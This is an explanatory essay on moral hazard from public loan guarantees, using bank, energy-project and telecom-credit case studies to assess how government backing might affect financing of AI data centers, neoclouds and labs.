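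Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011) tested this across wealthy countries in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*. According to their 2010 working paper, they used 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in thirty countries. They converted a credit rating agency's judgments of how likely each bank was to receive outside support into probabilities. For each bank, they then added up its rivals' market shares, weighting each share by that rival's chance of rescue. If one rival had 40 percent of the market and a 90 percent chance of rescue, and the only other rival had 30 percent and a 50 percent chance, the measure would be 36 plus 15, or 51 percent.

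Banks took significantly more risk when their competitors were more protected. For example, they had more problem loans and less equity. The protected banks themselves did not take more risk unless they were publicly owned.

The study covers a single year, so it shows that bank risk was correlated with competition from protected banks, but not that one followed the other. Countries with many protected banks may differ in other ways that encourage risk, such as weak supervision, although the economists controlled for several of these. Germany's experience also fits the theory poorly. Ending the public banks' guarantees should eventually have reduced the competitive pressure on their rivals and encouraged those rivals to take less risk, yet the other German banks became riskier after 2001. The recession could have hidden the effect, as could the transition period, because public banks could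 still raise guaranteed money until 2005.

### How far the bank evidence applies to AI companies

A bank's owners usually supply only a small part of its money. Before 2001, the German savings banks had about €4 of equity for every €100 of assets, so losing about 4 percent of their assets would have wiped out the owners' equity. Owners of data center vehicles often put up 20 to 30 percent of the cost, which should make them less willing to gamble with guaranteed debt.

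But how well equity protects lenders depends on how much a project's value can swing. A savings bank spreads its money over many local loans, while a data center may have one tenant. If the data center's value could easily fall by 20 percent in a year, a 25 percent equity stake would protect lenders less than a savings bank's 4 percent did.

Banks are less sensitive to guarantees in one respect, because much of their funding comes from insured depositors. These depositors supplied around 60 percent of the German savings banks' funding and paid little attention to risk even after the state guarantee ended. Lenders to data centers and neoclouds can examine a project and refuse to lend, so a public guarantee covering their loans would remove more market discipline than the German guarantee did.

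The comparison works less well for the frontier labs, which rely mostly on shareholders' money. But they also have large lease obligations, and a 20-year lease resembles debt because the lab owes fixed payments whether or not its business succeeds. A public guarantee of the rent could let a lab commit to more computing power than its own credit would support, as Nvidia's private guarantee does for OpenAI. The bank studies give some reason to expect such overcommitment. They don't measure anything like product safety testing, so they can't show whether a guarantee would change how a lab treats a dangerous model.

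Every bank in these studies had supervisors who could examine its accounts, and German supervisors could also seek to remove a bank's managers. No financial supervisor has comparable power over a neocloud or an AI lab, so the bank results could understate the effect of a guarantee in AI. On the other hand, Germany guaranteed everything its public banks owed, while the public loans that utilities have received are for fixed amounts and specific projects. A limited guarantee on one project should distort a company's decisions less.

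The evidence from publicly owned banks may not apply to private companies. Savings banks had a legal duty to serve their communities, and politicians had a say in running them. In the study of thirty countries, privately owned banks did not take more risk when they were protected. Dam and Koetter's results suggest that protection can also increase risk-taking at banks that are not publicly owned, since their data include private and cooperative banks. A public guarantee could therefore plausibly lead a private AI company to take more financial risk, but the evidence from German savings banks cannot be used to estimate how much more.

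The effect on rivals could matter more in AI than the effect on the protected company, because AI companies compete for the same chips, electricity and engineers. If one neocloud could borrow at close to the government's rate, it could pay more for power and charge customers less for computing. Competitors without that support would earn less, and some might accept weaker tenants or borrow more to keep up. Support could reduce rivals' profits this way only if it favored particular companies, as a guarantee for a single lab or data center developer would, but cheaper electricity for everyone on a grid would not.

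## The record of public backing for energy projects

Publicly backed energy projects are too few and too varied for the kind of statistical comparison economists made of German banks, but official audits describe several of them in detail. Assessing each one means asking what would have happened without the public money.

### Great Plains

In the early 1980s, five energy companies built a plant in Mercer County, North Dakota, that was the first in America to turn coal into natural gas on a commercial scale. The Energy Department guaranteed a loan of up to $2.02 billion from the Treasury's Federal Financing Bank. The loan was nonrecourse, so after a default the government could take the plant but not the companies' other assets.

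The partners finished the plant on time and within budget, according to *Synthetic Fuels* (1985), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By July 1985 they had borrowed $1.54 billion and put in about $493 million of their own. But the price of gas had fallen far below their forecasts. In January 1982 they had expected to charge $10.34 per million British thermal units in 1985 and $15.48 in 1990. By May 1985 they expected to charge $5.59 and $4.47 in those years, and their projection through 1996 had changed from a $2.2 billion profit to a $2.8 billion loss.

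Four pipeline companies had agreed to buy all the plant's gas for 25 years, but at a price tied to the prices of other fuels. The contracts therefore protected the plant from a lack of customers but not from a fall in energy prices.

The partners asked for more help. The federal Synthetic Fuels Corporation agreed in principle to guarantee prices, at a cost of up to $720 million, if the Energy Department also eased the terms of its loan. The department refused because it doubted that the plant could run for long at a reasonable cost to taxpayers. Two days later the partners defaulted and lost their investment, so the owners, at least, were not bailed out.

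The guarantee's terms let the project's partners bet on rising energy prices with less of their own money. GAO's *Economics Of The Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1983) estimated that the partners' parent companies could save up to $400 million in taxes by the end of 1984, against a planned investment of $517 million. If they had kept all those savings, they would have had only $117 million of their own money at stake beside a $1.5 billion loan. But they would have had to repay most of the savings if they stopped construction, which gave them a reason to finish the plant regardless of the forecasts.

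The closest thing to moral hazard in the Great Plains record is the partners' continued borrowing after the forecasts turned bad in March 1983. By the end of June they had borrowed $726 million, less than half of the final amount. They borrowed another $814 million before they defaulted, and supplied only about a fifth of the new money themselves. The department could have stopped lending if it no longer had reasonable assurance of repayment, but in 1983 it did not think that point had come. An unsubsidized owner might also have finished a half-built plant in the hope that prices would recover, but a private lender that saw those forecasts would have had good reason to demand more of the owners' money first.

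The default cost the government $1.64 billion, including interest. The department then ran the plant for three years, earning more than it spent on operations, and sold it to the power cooperative Basin Electric in 1988. The department valued the deal at about $600 million. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) valued it at $203 million, after removing tax credits that the buyer had agreed not to claim and cash that already belonged to the government.

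The government received $85 million at the sale and a share of later revenue, which had reached $380 million by February 2009, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Receives $57.2 Million in Revenue Sharing Agreement* (2009). Basin Electric's *DGC Fact Sheet* puts the final revenue share at more than $390 million. Together, the sale and the revenue share brought in about $475 million, less than a third of what the government paid out, even before adjusting for two decades of inflation. Basin Electric claims the government recovered more than $1.3 billion, but that includes $754 million for the unused tax credits.

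### Solyndra and the rest of the portfolio

Solyndra, a California start-up that made solar panels, became the best-known failure of a later loan program. In September 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed all of a $535 million loan for its new factory. The company had drawn about $528 million when it went bankrupt two years later.

*Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012), by the Treasury Office of Inspector General, reports that Treasury officials had about a day to review the terms. One official wrote that "the train really has left the station on this deal." Treasury officials wanted the owners to supply 35 percent of the project's cost rather than 27 percent, and they preferred a partial guarantee. If the guarantee had covered 80 percent of the loan, a private bank would have had $107 million at risk and therefore a reason to study the company.

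When Solyndra ran short of cash in early 2011, its investors lent it another $75 million, and the Department of Energy agreed that they could be repaid before part of the government's loan. The department had a sensible reason to agree, since private money might save the $500 million loan. But the new loan had first claim on whatever remained if the company failed, and the investors would still own the company if it recovered.

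After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General concluded in *The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, and that the department had missed warning signs. According to KSL's *Solyndra misrepresented facts to get loan guarantee*, a lawyer for the company's former chief executive denied this and blamed subsidized Chinese panels. Prosecutors brought no charges.

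Both explanations may be partly right. Panel prices collapsed, and two other American solar manufacturers that had no loans from the program, Evergreen Solar and SpectraWatt, went bankrupt the month before Solyndra. The guarantee probably let Solyndra build a bigger factory than it could have financed alone, which made the failure more expensive. If the company also deceived the department, that was closer to adverse selection or fraud than to moral hazard.

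Solyndra was also far from typical. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) examined the department's portfolio as of November 2014, which consisted of 34 loans and guarantees for 30 projects. Five had defaulted, and the department expected those defaults to cost $807 million, or 3.7 percent of the $21.7 billion it had paid out.

Of the 30 projects, 21 had long-term contracts to sell their power or other output, and none of those had defaulted. All five defaults came from the other nine, which included solar factories and electric car start-ups. Three of the five had started with a credit rating of CCC+, far below investment grade, so the department knew they were risky. The projects without contracts were also often newer companies with less proven products. Still, the record gives some reason to expect that a restarted reactor with a 20-year contract from Microsoft will repay its loan, and much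 less reason to expect the same of a business that builds before it has customers.

By September 2025 the loss rate had fallen to 2.1 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *Portfolio*. Actual and estimated losses had risen to $1.03 billion, but the amount paid out had more than doubled, to $49 billion. Many of the newer loans have had little time to default, so the lower rate is not yet evidence of better lending. The department also reports receiving $6.2 billion in interest, but the Treasury's borrowing costs have not been deducted from that figure, so subtracting the losses from it does not give a profit.

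The losses might have been smaller with better supervision. GAO found that from 2009 to 2013 the department lent without a fully developed system for monitoring its loans. The loan office may have trouble again. In *The DOE's loan office enters its 'energy dominance' era*, Krawczyk reported in late 2025 that half of its staff had left voluntarily, others had lost their jobs, and Congress had sharply cut the fund that covers unpaid loans.

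A 2 to 4 percent loss rate shows that the department's lending has not been a disaster for taxpayers. It is much weaker evidence about moral hazard, because a utility can waste money on a plant, recover the cost from its customers and repay the loan in full.

### How the government prices a guarantee

The Energy Department is supposed to charge borrowers, or obtain from Congress, enough to cover the losses it expects. *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (Kiska and Lucas, 2011), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains how the department estimates those losses. The department gives each project a credit rating and looks up how often corporate bonds with the same rating have defaulted. It then assumes it will recover a certain share of the debt after a default. If a $1 billion loan has a 10 percent chance of default and the government would recover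 55 percent, the expected loss is 10 percent of $450 million, or $45 million. Real estimates spread the defaults and recoveries over many years and convert them to today's money at the Treasury's interest rate.

The fee may be too low, first, because that interest rate leaves out the market risk that a private guarantor would charge for. For loans rated between A and BB, with 55 percent recovered after a default, Kiska and Lucas put the official cost at 1 to 6 percent of the amount lent and the price a private guarantor would charge at 9 to 21 percent.

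The second reason is that the department started from a similar recovery rate for every project. Suppose two reactors each have a 10 percent chance of default. The first belongs to a utility that can bill its customers, so the government would recover 80 percent of the loan, and its expected loss is 2 percent. The second is a standalone project, so the government would recover only 10 percent, and its expected loss is 9 percent. If the department assumes a 45 percent recovery for both, it charges each a fee of 5.5 percent. Only the riskier borrower accepts, so for every $1 billion it guarantees, the government collects $55 million against an expected loss of $90 million. Raising the fee may not help, because it drives away the remaining safe borrowers.

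Real refusals are harder to interpret. In 2010, Constellation turned down a guarantee for a new reactor in Maryland because of the fee. But the plant would have had no captive customers to bill, so it was probably one of the riskier projects seeking a guarantee. Forecasts of local demand had also weakened.

Cost overruns create a third problem, because a half-finished reactor may need more money and the government may be the only lender willing to supply it. Kiska and Lucas point out that some people may therefore see an implicit guarantee on more debt than the contract covers. The formal guarantee covers only the debt, so it leaves out nearly all the cost of a nuclear accident.

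These methods made a large difference at Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia. By November 2014 the department had guaranteed $6.2 billion of loans for two new reactors there. It expected to come out slightly ahead, and GAO reported that the borrowers had paid nothing toward the cost of the guarantees. At 9 to 21 percent of the loan amount, the guarantees would have been worth roughly $560 million to $1.3 billion. Vogtle's owners were established utilities, so the subsidy was probably near the bottom of that range, but even $560 million is substantial.

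The study also helps explain why the taxpayers' loss rate can be misleading for utilities. Owners canceled 48 of 117 privately owned American reactors begun in the 1960s and 1970s, and almost all of the 117 ran well over budget. Yet bondholders rarely lost money. Shareholders, ratepayers and the government bore most of the losses.

### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

Two pairs of reactors in neighboring states allow an unusually close comparison of projects with and without federal loan support. Georgia Power and its partners began Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle at about the same time as South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper began two units at V.C. Summer. Both projects relied on Westinghouse to deliver its AP1000, a new design that nobody had yet built in the United States. Vogtle's owners received about $12 billion of federal loans and guarantees. The Energy Department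 had also shortlisted V.C. Summer, but its owners never closed a deal.

| | Vogtle Units 3 and 4 | V.C. Summer Units 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal loan support | About $12 billion | None |
| Charges to customers during construction | Yes | Yes |
| First budget | About $14 billion | About $9.8 billion |
| Cost | About $35 billion | About $9 billion when canceled |
| Outcome | Completed in 2023 and 2024 | Abandoned in July 2017 |
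| Who paid | Ratepayers, shareholders and Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba | Ratepayers, shareholders and Toshiba |

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026) gives Vogtle's final cost, and T&D World's *DOE Delivers $26.5 Billion in Loans to Southern Co. for 16 GW* (2026) gives the federal support and the completion dates.

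Federal loans alone cannot explain the overruns at the Vogtle nuclear plant, because the V.C. Summer nuclear project, which had no federal loans, also ran over budget. By 2017, V.C. Summer was expected to cost its owners more than $25 billion to finish. The causes at both sites included an incomplete design, inexperienced suppliers and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse in March 2017.

Laws in both states gave the utilities a different kind of public backing by letting them charge customers for financing costs during construction. South Carolina's law, passed in 2007, also let a utility recover prudent spending on a plant it later abandoned. SCE&G raised its rates nine times, until charges for the project made up about 18 percent of a household's bill. Its customers had paid about $2 billion by the time it abandoned the project.

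This arrangement protected SCE&G's owners more directly than a federal guarantee would have, because a guarantee repays lenders but lets owners lose their investment. It also gave managers a reason to keep the project going and avoid alarming regulators. In 2016 the engineering company Bechtel warned the project's owners that their schedule was unrealistic, and SCE&G kept the findings from its regulators. Two executives of its parent company, SCANA, later went to prison for fraud over their statements about the project. This is good evidence of moral hazard, though the protection came from customers rather than the federal government.

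Customers paid only part of the cost. Toshiba settled its obligations to the owners for about $2.2 billion. The utility Dominion bought SCANA in 2019 and agreed to absorb some of the cost, but SCANA's customers still owed about $2.3 billion over the next 20 years. Santee Cooper has no shareholders, so its customers were left with roughly $4 billion of debt. Demand for power for data centers has since revived interest in the site, and in October 2025 Santee Cooper chose the investment firm Brookfield to explore finishing the reactors.

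Georgia regulators let Georgia Power charge its customers for about $7.6 billion of the Vogtle nuclear plant's construction costs, in addition to the financing charges they had been paying since 2011. Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, wrote off just over $3 billion. Toshiba paid the plant's owners about $3.7 billion, and customers of the smaller owners paid much of the rest. Federal taxpayers have so far lost nothing on the loans for the plant.

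Federal money may have mattered most in 2017, when the owners of Vogtle and V.C. Summer had to decide whether to continue. Two months after V.C. Summer's owners quit, the Energy Department offered Vogtle's owners another $3.7 billion, and Georgia's regulators voted that December to continue the project. Stopping would have required Georgia Power to repay its existing federal loans within five years. This looks a lot like the implicit guarantee that Kiska and Lucas described, in which an overrun leads to more federal lending.

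But two projects are a very small sample, and they differed in other ways. Southern was much larger than SCANA and could borrow more easily, Toshiba paid the Georgia project more, and Santee Cooper no longer wanted to pay its share of V.C. Summer. Georgia's troubled project did produce two working reactors. The comparison suggests that federal loans helped keep it going, and gives no sign that they caused the trouble.

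### Why a utility may build too much

Regulated utilities have a reason to favor expensive projects even without federal loans or special laws. Regulators usually let a utility recover its fuel and labor costs without a profit but earn a return on the money it invests in plants and power lines. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a utility gains by using more capital than it needs if the allowed return exceeds what investors require.

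Imagine a utility whose investors require 8 percent and whose regulator allows 10 percent. It can meet new demand by upgrading old equipment for $1 billion and spending $180 million a year on fuel and labor, or by building a $3 billion plant that costs only $40 million a year to run. Leaving aside taxes and depreciation, these are the yearly figures:

| In millions of dollars a year | Upgrade | New plant |
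|---|---|---|
| True cost, with capital at 8 percent | 260 | 280 |
| Customers pay, with capital at 10 percent | 280 | 340 |
| Owners earn above what they require | 20 | 60 |

The new plant is the more expensive way to supply the same power, but the owners earn three times as much from it.

In Averch and Johnson's model, an unregulated company would add capital until the last dollar of it earned exactly its cost, *r*. A regulated utility behaves as though capital cost only

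*r* − λ(*s* − *r*) / (1 − λ),

where *s* is the allowed return and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the regulation limits its profit. If *s* equals *r*, the second term disappears and so does the incentive to overbuild. If *s* is below *r*, the utility would rather not invest at all.

In the model, regulators hold the return at *s* all the time. In practice they reset prices every few years, and between reviews a utility can often keep what it saves, which encourages it to economize. Regulators can also refuse to let a utility charge customers for a wasteful plant, as they did in the 1980s, when several utilities had to absorb billions of dollars of nuclear costs.

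Early tests gave mixed results. Léon Courville (1974) and Craig Petersen (1975) found that American electric utilities used too much capital, but William Boyes (1976) did not. All three had to estimate how much capital an efficient utility would have used, and their estimates depended heavily on how they modeled costs.

More recent work avoids some of that difficulty. Meredith Fowlie found in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (2010) that when coal plants had to comply with a limit on nitrogen oxide pollution, those in deregulated markets were less likely than similar regulated plants to choose the equipment that required the most capital. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (2022), Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis used decades of regulators' decisions to estimate that raising the allowed return on shareholders' money by one percentage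 point increases a utility's new investment by about 5 percent. The effect therefore seems real but moderate. It would enlarge a construction program, but it is too small to explain why a reactor costs more than twice its budget.

Any utility that owns power plants and earns a regulated return on them has the same incentive when it builds for data centers. Georgia Power is a clear case, since its regulators allow a return of about 10.5 percent on shareholders' money. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that in 2025 the regulators approved almost 10 gigawatts of new resources, nearly all for data centers, at a cost of up to $60 billion by some estimates. Critics said some of the new capacity was unnecessary.

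Uncertain demand makes the incentive to overbuild worse. The utility in Averch and Johnson's model knows how much power its customers want, but Georgia Power has to forecast what an industry whose plans change a lot will need in ten years. A high forecast justifies more investment, and if it is wrong, shareholders lose only the costs that regulators refuse to pass on to customers.

The Energy Department requires Southern's utilities to pass the interest savings from their 2026 federal loans to customers, so the loans do not directly increase shareholders' return on each dollar invested. Cheaper debt can still make a large building program easier to approve, because each plant adds less to bills. In much of PJM's territory, by contrast, independent companies own the power plants and earn no regulated return, so the Averch-Johnson effect applies mainly to the power lines.

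### Making data centers pay for unused capacity

Since 2025, several states have required large new customers to sign contracts to pay for power whether or not they use it. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators approved some of the strictest terms for AEP Ohio, a utility that delivers power but does not own power plants. A new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. A company that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 100 must therefore pay for 425. The company must also show that it can afford to pay, and it owes a fee if it ends the contract early.

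After the rule took effect, data center requests in AEP Ohio's queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had been able to request power in several places at little cost and build in only one, so much of the original demand was probably speculative. Some developers may have moved their projects to states with easier terms or decided to generate their own electricity. Even so, the drop supports consumer advocates' argument to PJM that companies exaggerate less when they have to pay for what they request.

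These contracts usually end long before the equipment wears out. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants for about $3.2 billion, largely to supply Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's contract lasts 15 years. If customers pay off the plants evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will remain unpaid when the contract ends. Other customers could have to pay it if Meta leaves and nobody else needs the power.

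If a special-purpose vehicle with one building signs the contract and then defaults, the utility may also have little to collect. Ohio's financial test, collateral and a parent company's guarantee all reduce that risk.

A utility earns the same on a new plant with or without binding contracts. A signed contract may even make it easier for the utility to win approval for an expensive plant, so regulators still have to ask whether a smaller plant, an upgrade or purchased power would meet the same demand at lower cost.

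## The record of public lending in telecom

In 1996 the US government sold licenses for mobile phone networks on credit, and many of the buyers could not pay. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, had sold the earlier A and B blocks of licenses mainly to large companies that paid in cash. It reserved the next block, the C block, for small businesses because Congress wanted them to take part in the new industry.

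### The C-block auction

A C-block winner paid 10 percent of its bid at the start and owed the rest over ten years. The interest rate matched the Treasury's own borrowing rate, between 6.5 and 7 percent, and the company owed only interest for the first six years. At 7 percent, a company that bid $100 million could hold its license for those six years by paying $10 million down and $6.3 million a year in interest.

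Eighty-nine bidders won C block licenses, for a total of $10.2 billion. The A and B block winners had paid $7.7 billion for about twice as much radio spectrum. Economists compare such prices per megahertz per person covered. On that measure, the C block sold for $1.35 and the A and B blocks for $0.51.

A small down payment and the chance to default turn a bid into an option to buy. Suppose a license will be worth either $200 million or $20 million, with equal chances. A cash bidder can pay at most the average, $110 million, without expecting a loss. Suppose instead that the bidder pays 10 percent down, owes no interest, and can return the license rather than pay the balance if it is worth only $20 million. It can bid about $182 million and still expect to break even, because it gains about $18 million if the license is worth $200 million and loses its $18 million down payment if it isn't.

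The high bid costs the government nothing in this example. Half the time it collects $182 million. The other half, it keeps $18 million and recovers a license worth $20 million, so it still averages $110 million. It loses only if it cannot recover the license quickly, as happened with the C block.

Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, works out who wins an auction like this. The bidders in the model differ only in how much money they have, and a bidder that defaults loses all of it. Suppose the license has a 20 percent chance of being worthless, and borrowing costs 10 percent over the life of the loan. An extra $1 million of its own money saves a bidder $100,000 in borrowing costs when the license is good, or $80,000 on average. But the bidder loses that $1 million if it defaults, an average loss of $200,000. Richer bidders therefore bid less, and the poorest bidder wins. With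 these odds, the richest bidder wins only if borrowing costs more than 25 percent.

Subsidized credit can still benefit the seller. If the interest rate stays above that threshold, cheaper loans let poorer bidders offer more, which forces richer ones to raise their bids. The richest bidder still wins and needs to borrow the least.

*Bidding into the Red* (Board 2007) finds that when bidders can go bankrupt, auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid produce higher prices and more bankruptcies than auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. The seller should therefore avoid second-price auctions if bankruptcy is very costly. The FCC's auction resembled a second-price auction because prices rose in rounds and a winner had to offer only slightly more than its last rival.

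### How much the credit raised prices

*Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, put the value of the low interest rate at 20 to 40 percent of a winning bid. A C-block price of $1.35 was therefore equivalent to roughly $0.80 to $1.10 in cash, and the loan terms explained one-third to two-thirds of the price gap between the C block and the A and B blocks.

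Stronger competition explained some of the rest. C-block bidders' deposits were enough to compete for 6.7 times the licenses on offer, compared with 1.9 times in the earlier auction. Mobile phone use had also grown during the year between the two sales. In Chicago, where large companies had competed hard for the A and B licenses, those licenses sold for $1.05. The C-block price there, adjusted for cheap interest, was between $0.93 and $1.24. The chance of default can therefore explain little of the difference in Chicago, although easy credit had attracted some of the extra competitors.

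The table compares prices per megahertz per person, adjusted for the value of any cheap credit. The 1999 price is a rough estimate based on the total bids and the share of the C block on sale.

| Licenses | Who could bid | Credit | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B blocks, 1994–95 | Large and small companies | None for most buyers | $0.51 |
| C block, 1995–96 | Small businesses | 10 percent down, ten years to pay | $0.80 to $1.10 |
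| D and E blocks, 1996–97 | Large and small companies | None | $0.37 |
| F block, 1996–97 | Small businesses | Installments on less generous terms | Under $0.25 |
| Returned C-block licenses, 1999 | Mostly small businesses | None | About $0.17 |

The F-block results suggest that credit alone did not cause the high C-block prices. F-block buyers could also pay in installments, yet they paid less than companies that bought very similar D and E licenses for cash in the same auction. The F block had less generous credit terms and fewer bidders than the C block, so easy credit may inflate prices mainly when many companies want the same thing.

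The 1999 sale suggests the opposite. Without installment credit, small businesses paid about an eighth of the original C-block price. But by early 2001, cash bidders were offering several times what C-block winners had bid. Price swings this large make it impossible to isolate the effect of the credit. The credit probably raised the 1996 bids by more than the value of the low interest rate, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much more.

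### NextWave in bankruptcy

NextWave, a company formed for the auction, was the largest C-block winner, with bids of $4.74 billion for 63 licenses. It counted as a small business, but its backers included the wireless company Qualcomm and the electronics maker Sony. They could lose only what they had invested, however large NextWave's debt became.

NextWave and other winners soon struggled to raise the money to pay the FCC and build their networks. In March 1997 the second-largest winner, Pocket Communications, went bankrupt, and the FCC suspended everyone's payments. *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction* (Moore, 1997) reported that most licensees would need their debt cut by at least half before private investors would fund them.

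NextWave asked for 20 years to pay, with nothing due for the first eight years and the whole principal due in the final year. By its own calculation, this would have cut the market value of its debt from almost $27 to about $14 for each person its licenses covered. The federal budget would have shown a much smaller loss, because budget rules valued the debt at the Treasury's interest rate. NextWave paid that same rate, so postponing the payments did not reduce their official value.

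The FCC offered ways to return licenses but refused to forgive large amounts of debt. Moore had warned that forgiveness would lead future bidders to count on a discount after the auction, a problem known as the soft budget constraint. Winners of other auctions who were not in financial trouble had already asked for the same relief.

NextWave filed for bankruptcy on June 8, 1998, the deadline for choosing one of the FCC's options. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief, *FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*, describes what followed. A bankruptcy judge found that when NextWave signed for the debt, the licenses were worth far less than it had bid, and reduced what it owed to just over $1 billion. An appeals court overturned that decision. The FCC then declared the licenses canceled and held a new auction, which drew bids totaling $15.85 billion.

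In January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law protected NextWave's licenses, as Carlson (2003) reported in *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*. The ruling voided the resale of the licenses. Justice Stephen Breyer objected that any other seller could repossess a product when the buyer missed payments, according to UPI (2003).

NextWave settled with the FCC in 2004. *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services* (Musick 2005) reports that the company returned 62 of its 95 licenses to clear its debt. It sold some of the others to Cingular for $1.4 billion, of which the FCC received $714 million, and began selling the rest to Verizon for $3 billion. That left about $3.7 billion for NextWave's other creditors and its owners. The company had put down only about $474 million on its C-block bids. Bankruptcy had let NextWave keep its option on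 the licenses until prices recovered, and that option turned out to be worth far more than a low interest rate.

Phone customers bore much of the cost. Most of the C block sat unused for years while companies returned their licenses or fought over them in court. Musick cites estimates that the delay cost consumers nearly $40 billion in higher prices and missing service. These estimates depend on guesses about how much new competitors would have lowered prices, but even a quarter of that amount would exceed the $4 billion to $6 billion that Moore expected the defaults to add to the budget.

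The C block suggests that public credit does the most damage when a company has little of its own money at stake and the government cannot seize what it financed. The federal energy loans are safer on the first count, since they cover at most 80 percent of a project's cost. But they put cash at risk, while the FCC only let buyers delay paying for licenses that cost it almost nothing to create. By the time the borrower behind a power plant or data center defaults, it has already spent the lender's money on construction and equipment.

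### Rural broadband

The Agriculture Department lends to companies that build internet networks in rural areas. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2014) examined the 100 loans that one of the department's programs approved between 2003 and 2013, worth about $2 billion. Borrowers had repaid nine of the loans, were still repaying 48, and had defaulted on 18. The department had canceled the other 25 before paying anything out.

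A private but government-sponsored lender told GAO that only 1 to 3 percent of its broadband clients failed to complete their projects. Comparing the department's loans with that lender's gives only weak evidence of moral hazard, because the department's job is to lend where private lenders see too little profit. Most defaults on the department's loans happened because too few people subscribed, which could reflect a poor location as easily as a careless company. The department had not studied what its failed loans had in common.

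In 2005 the USDA Office of Inspector General found that the department had approved about $180 million of loans without complete applications.

The program's largest loan went to Open Range Communications, which planned wireless service for more than 500 communities in 17 states. The Agriculture Department first turned the company down, according to Politico's *Open Range's network to nowhere draws fire*, but approved a $267 million loan in March 2008. Open Range went bankrupt in October 2011, after the government stopped lending to it. The company had drawn $73.5 million, according to Next TV's *House E&C Seeks Documents on RUS Broadband Loan to Bankrupt Open Range*. The department paid out the loan in stages, so the remaining $193.5 million was never at risk.

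Open Range, often mentioned alongside Solyndra, put private money at risk as well as public money. It had raised $100 million from private investors, according to Converge Digest, more than it drew from the government. The bankruptcy trustee blamed federal officials for mishandling the loan. The Washington Times (2012) reported a proposed settlement that would give the government $1.75 million and more than a third of anything the trustee won from investors and former executives. The public loan clearly enlarged the project, but the record doesn't show that it made the investors careless.

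Cheap loans don't always attract borrowers, either. GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026) found that another Agriculture Department program had committed only about a tenth of the $4.6 billion Congress provided for fiscal years 2019 to 2025. Officials said companies preferred grants from other programs.

In 2020 the FCC used a reverse auction, in which the company that asks for the smallest subsidy wins, to choose companies it would pay to build rural networks. *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*, a page by USAC, which runs the program for the FCC, reports that 180 bidders won a total of $9.2 billion, to be paid over ten years. By 2025, awards worth $3.3 billion, or 36 percent of the total, had ended in default, according to Fierce Network. Those awards covered about 1.9 million homes and businesses.

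Broadband Breakfast's *What Happens to the Estimated $2.8 Billion in RDOF Defaults?* attributes most of the defaults, nearly $2.5 billion, to LTD Broadband, SpaceX and Starry. Community Networks' *Worries Mount Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Default Money Will Be Wasted* recounts that Starry gave up its $269 million award and then announced it would file for bankruptcy. The FCC rejected the other two companies' applications in 2022 because it doubted they could deliver the promised service. SpaceX disputed that assessment.

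The FCC closely examined most companies' plans only after the companies had won, so a company could bid first and find out later whether it could finance the network. Data center developers in Ohio could similarly request power before deciding where to build. Telecompetitor quotes a complaint that many sound local providers lost to low bidders who later defaulted. The government withheld most of the money, so the main victims were households that had to wait for service. As in the C block, bids that cost little to abandon attracted companies that might never be able to honor them.

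### The fiber boom

Telecom companies made a much larger mistake in the same period, almost entirely with private money. Between 1996 and 2001, WorldCom, Global Crossing, Level 3 and others laid fiber-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. They raised hundreds of billions of dollars from shareholders, bond investors and banks, and no federal guarantee covered their debts. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, much as Nvidia now supports neoclouds.

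Bad forecasts caused much of the damage. WorldCom's internet subsidiary spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. New equipment also let each strand of fiber carry far more data, so companies needed fewer strands than they had planned.

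Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which had committed a huge accounting fraud, followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Shareholders lost nearly everything and lenders took heavy losses, but the government did not rescue either company.

The cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought them for a fraction of their original cost. Verizon acquired WorldCom's network in 2006. Level 3, which had survived the crash, bought Global Crossing in 2011. Level 3 now belongs to Lumen, which sells fiber capacity to companies that connect AI data centers.

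The fiber boom shows that an infrastructure bubble can form without a public guarantee. Investors with their own money at risk believed the same forecasts as the companies they funded, and market discipline came only after companies had laid most of the cable. So far, public support has probably also not led AI companies to build much more, because private investors have supplied most of the money.

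A guarantee could still make such a bubble larger or longer. In the C-block auction, held during the same telecom boom, public credit let start-ups with no customers bid higher prices than AT&T had paid a year earlier. Public support for AI would matter most if it similarly financed companies that private lenders had refused, or kept financing available after those lenders had stopped lending.

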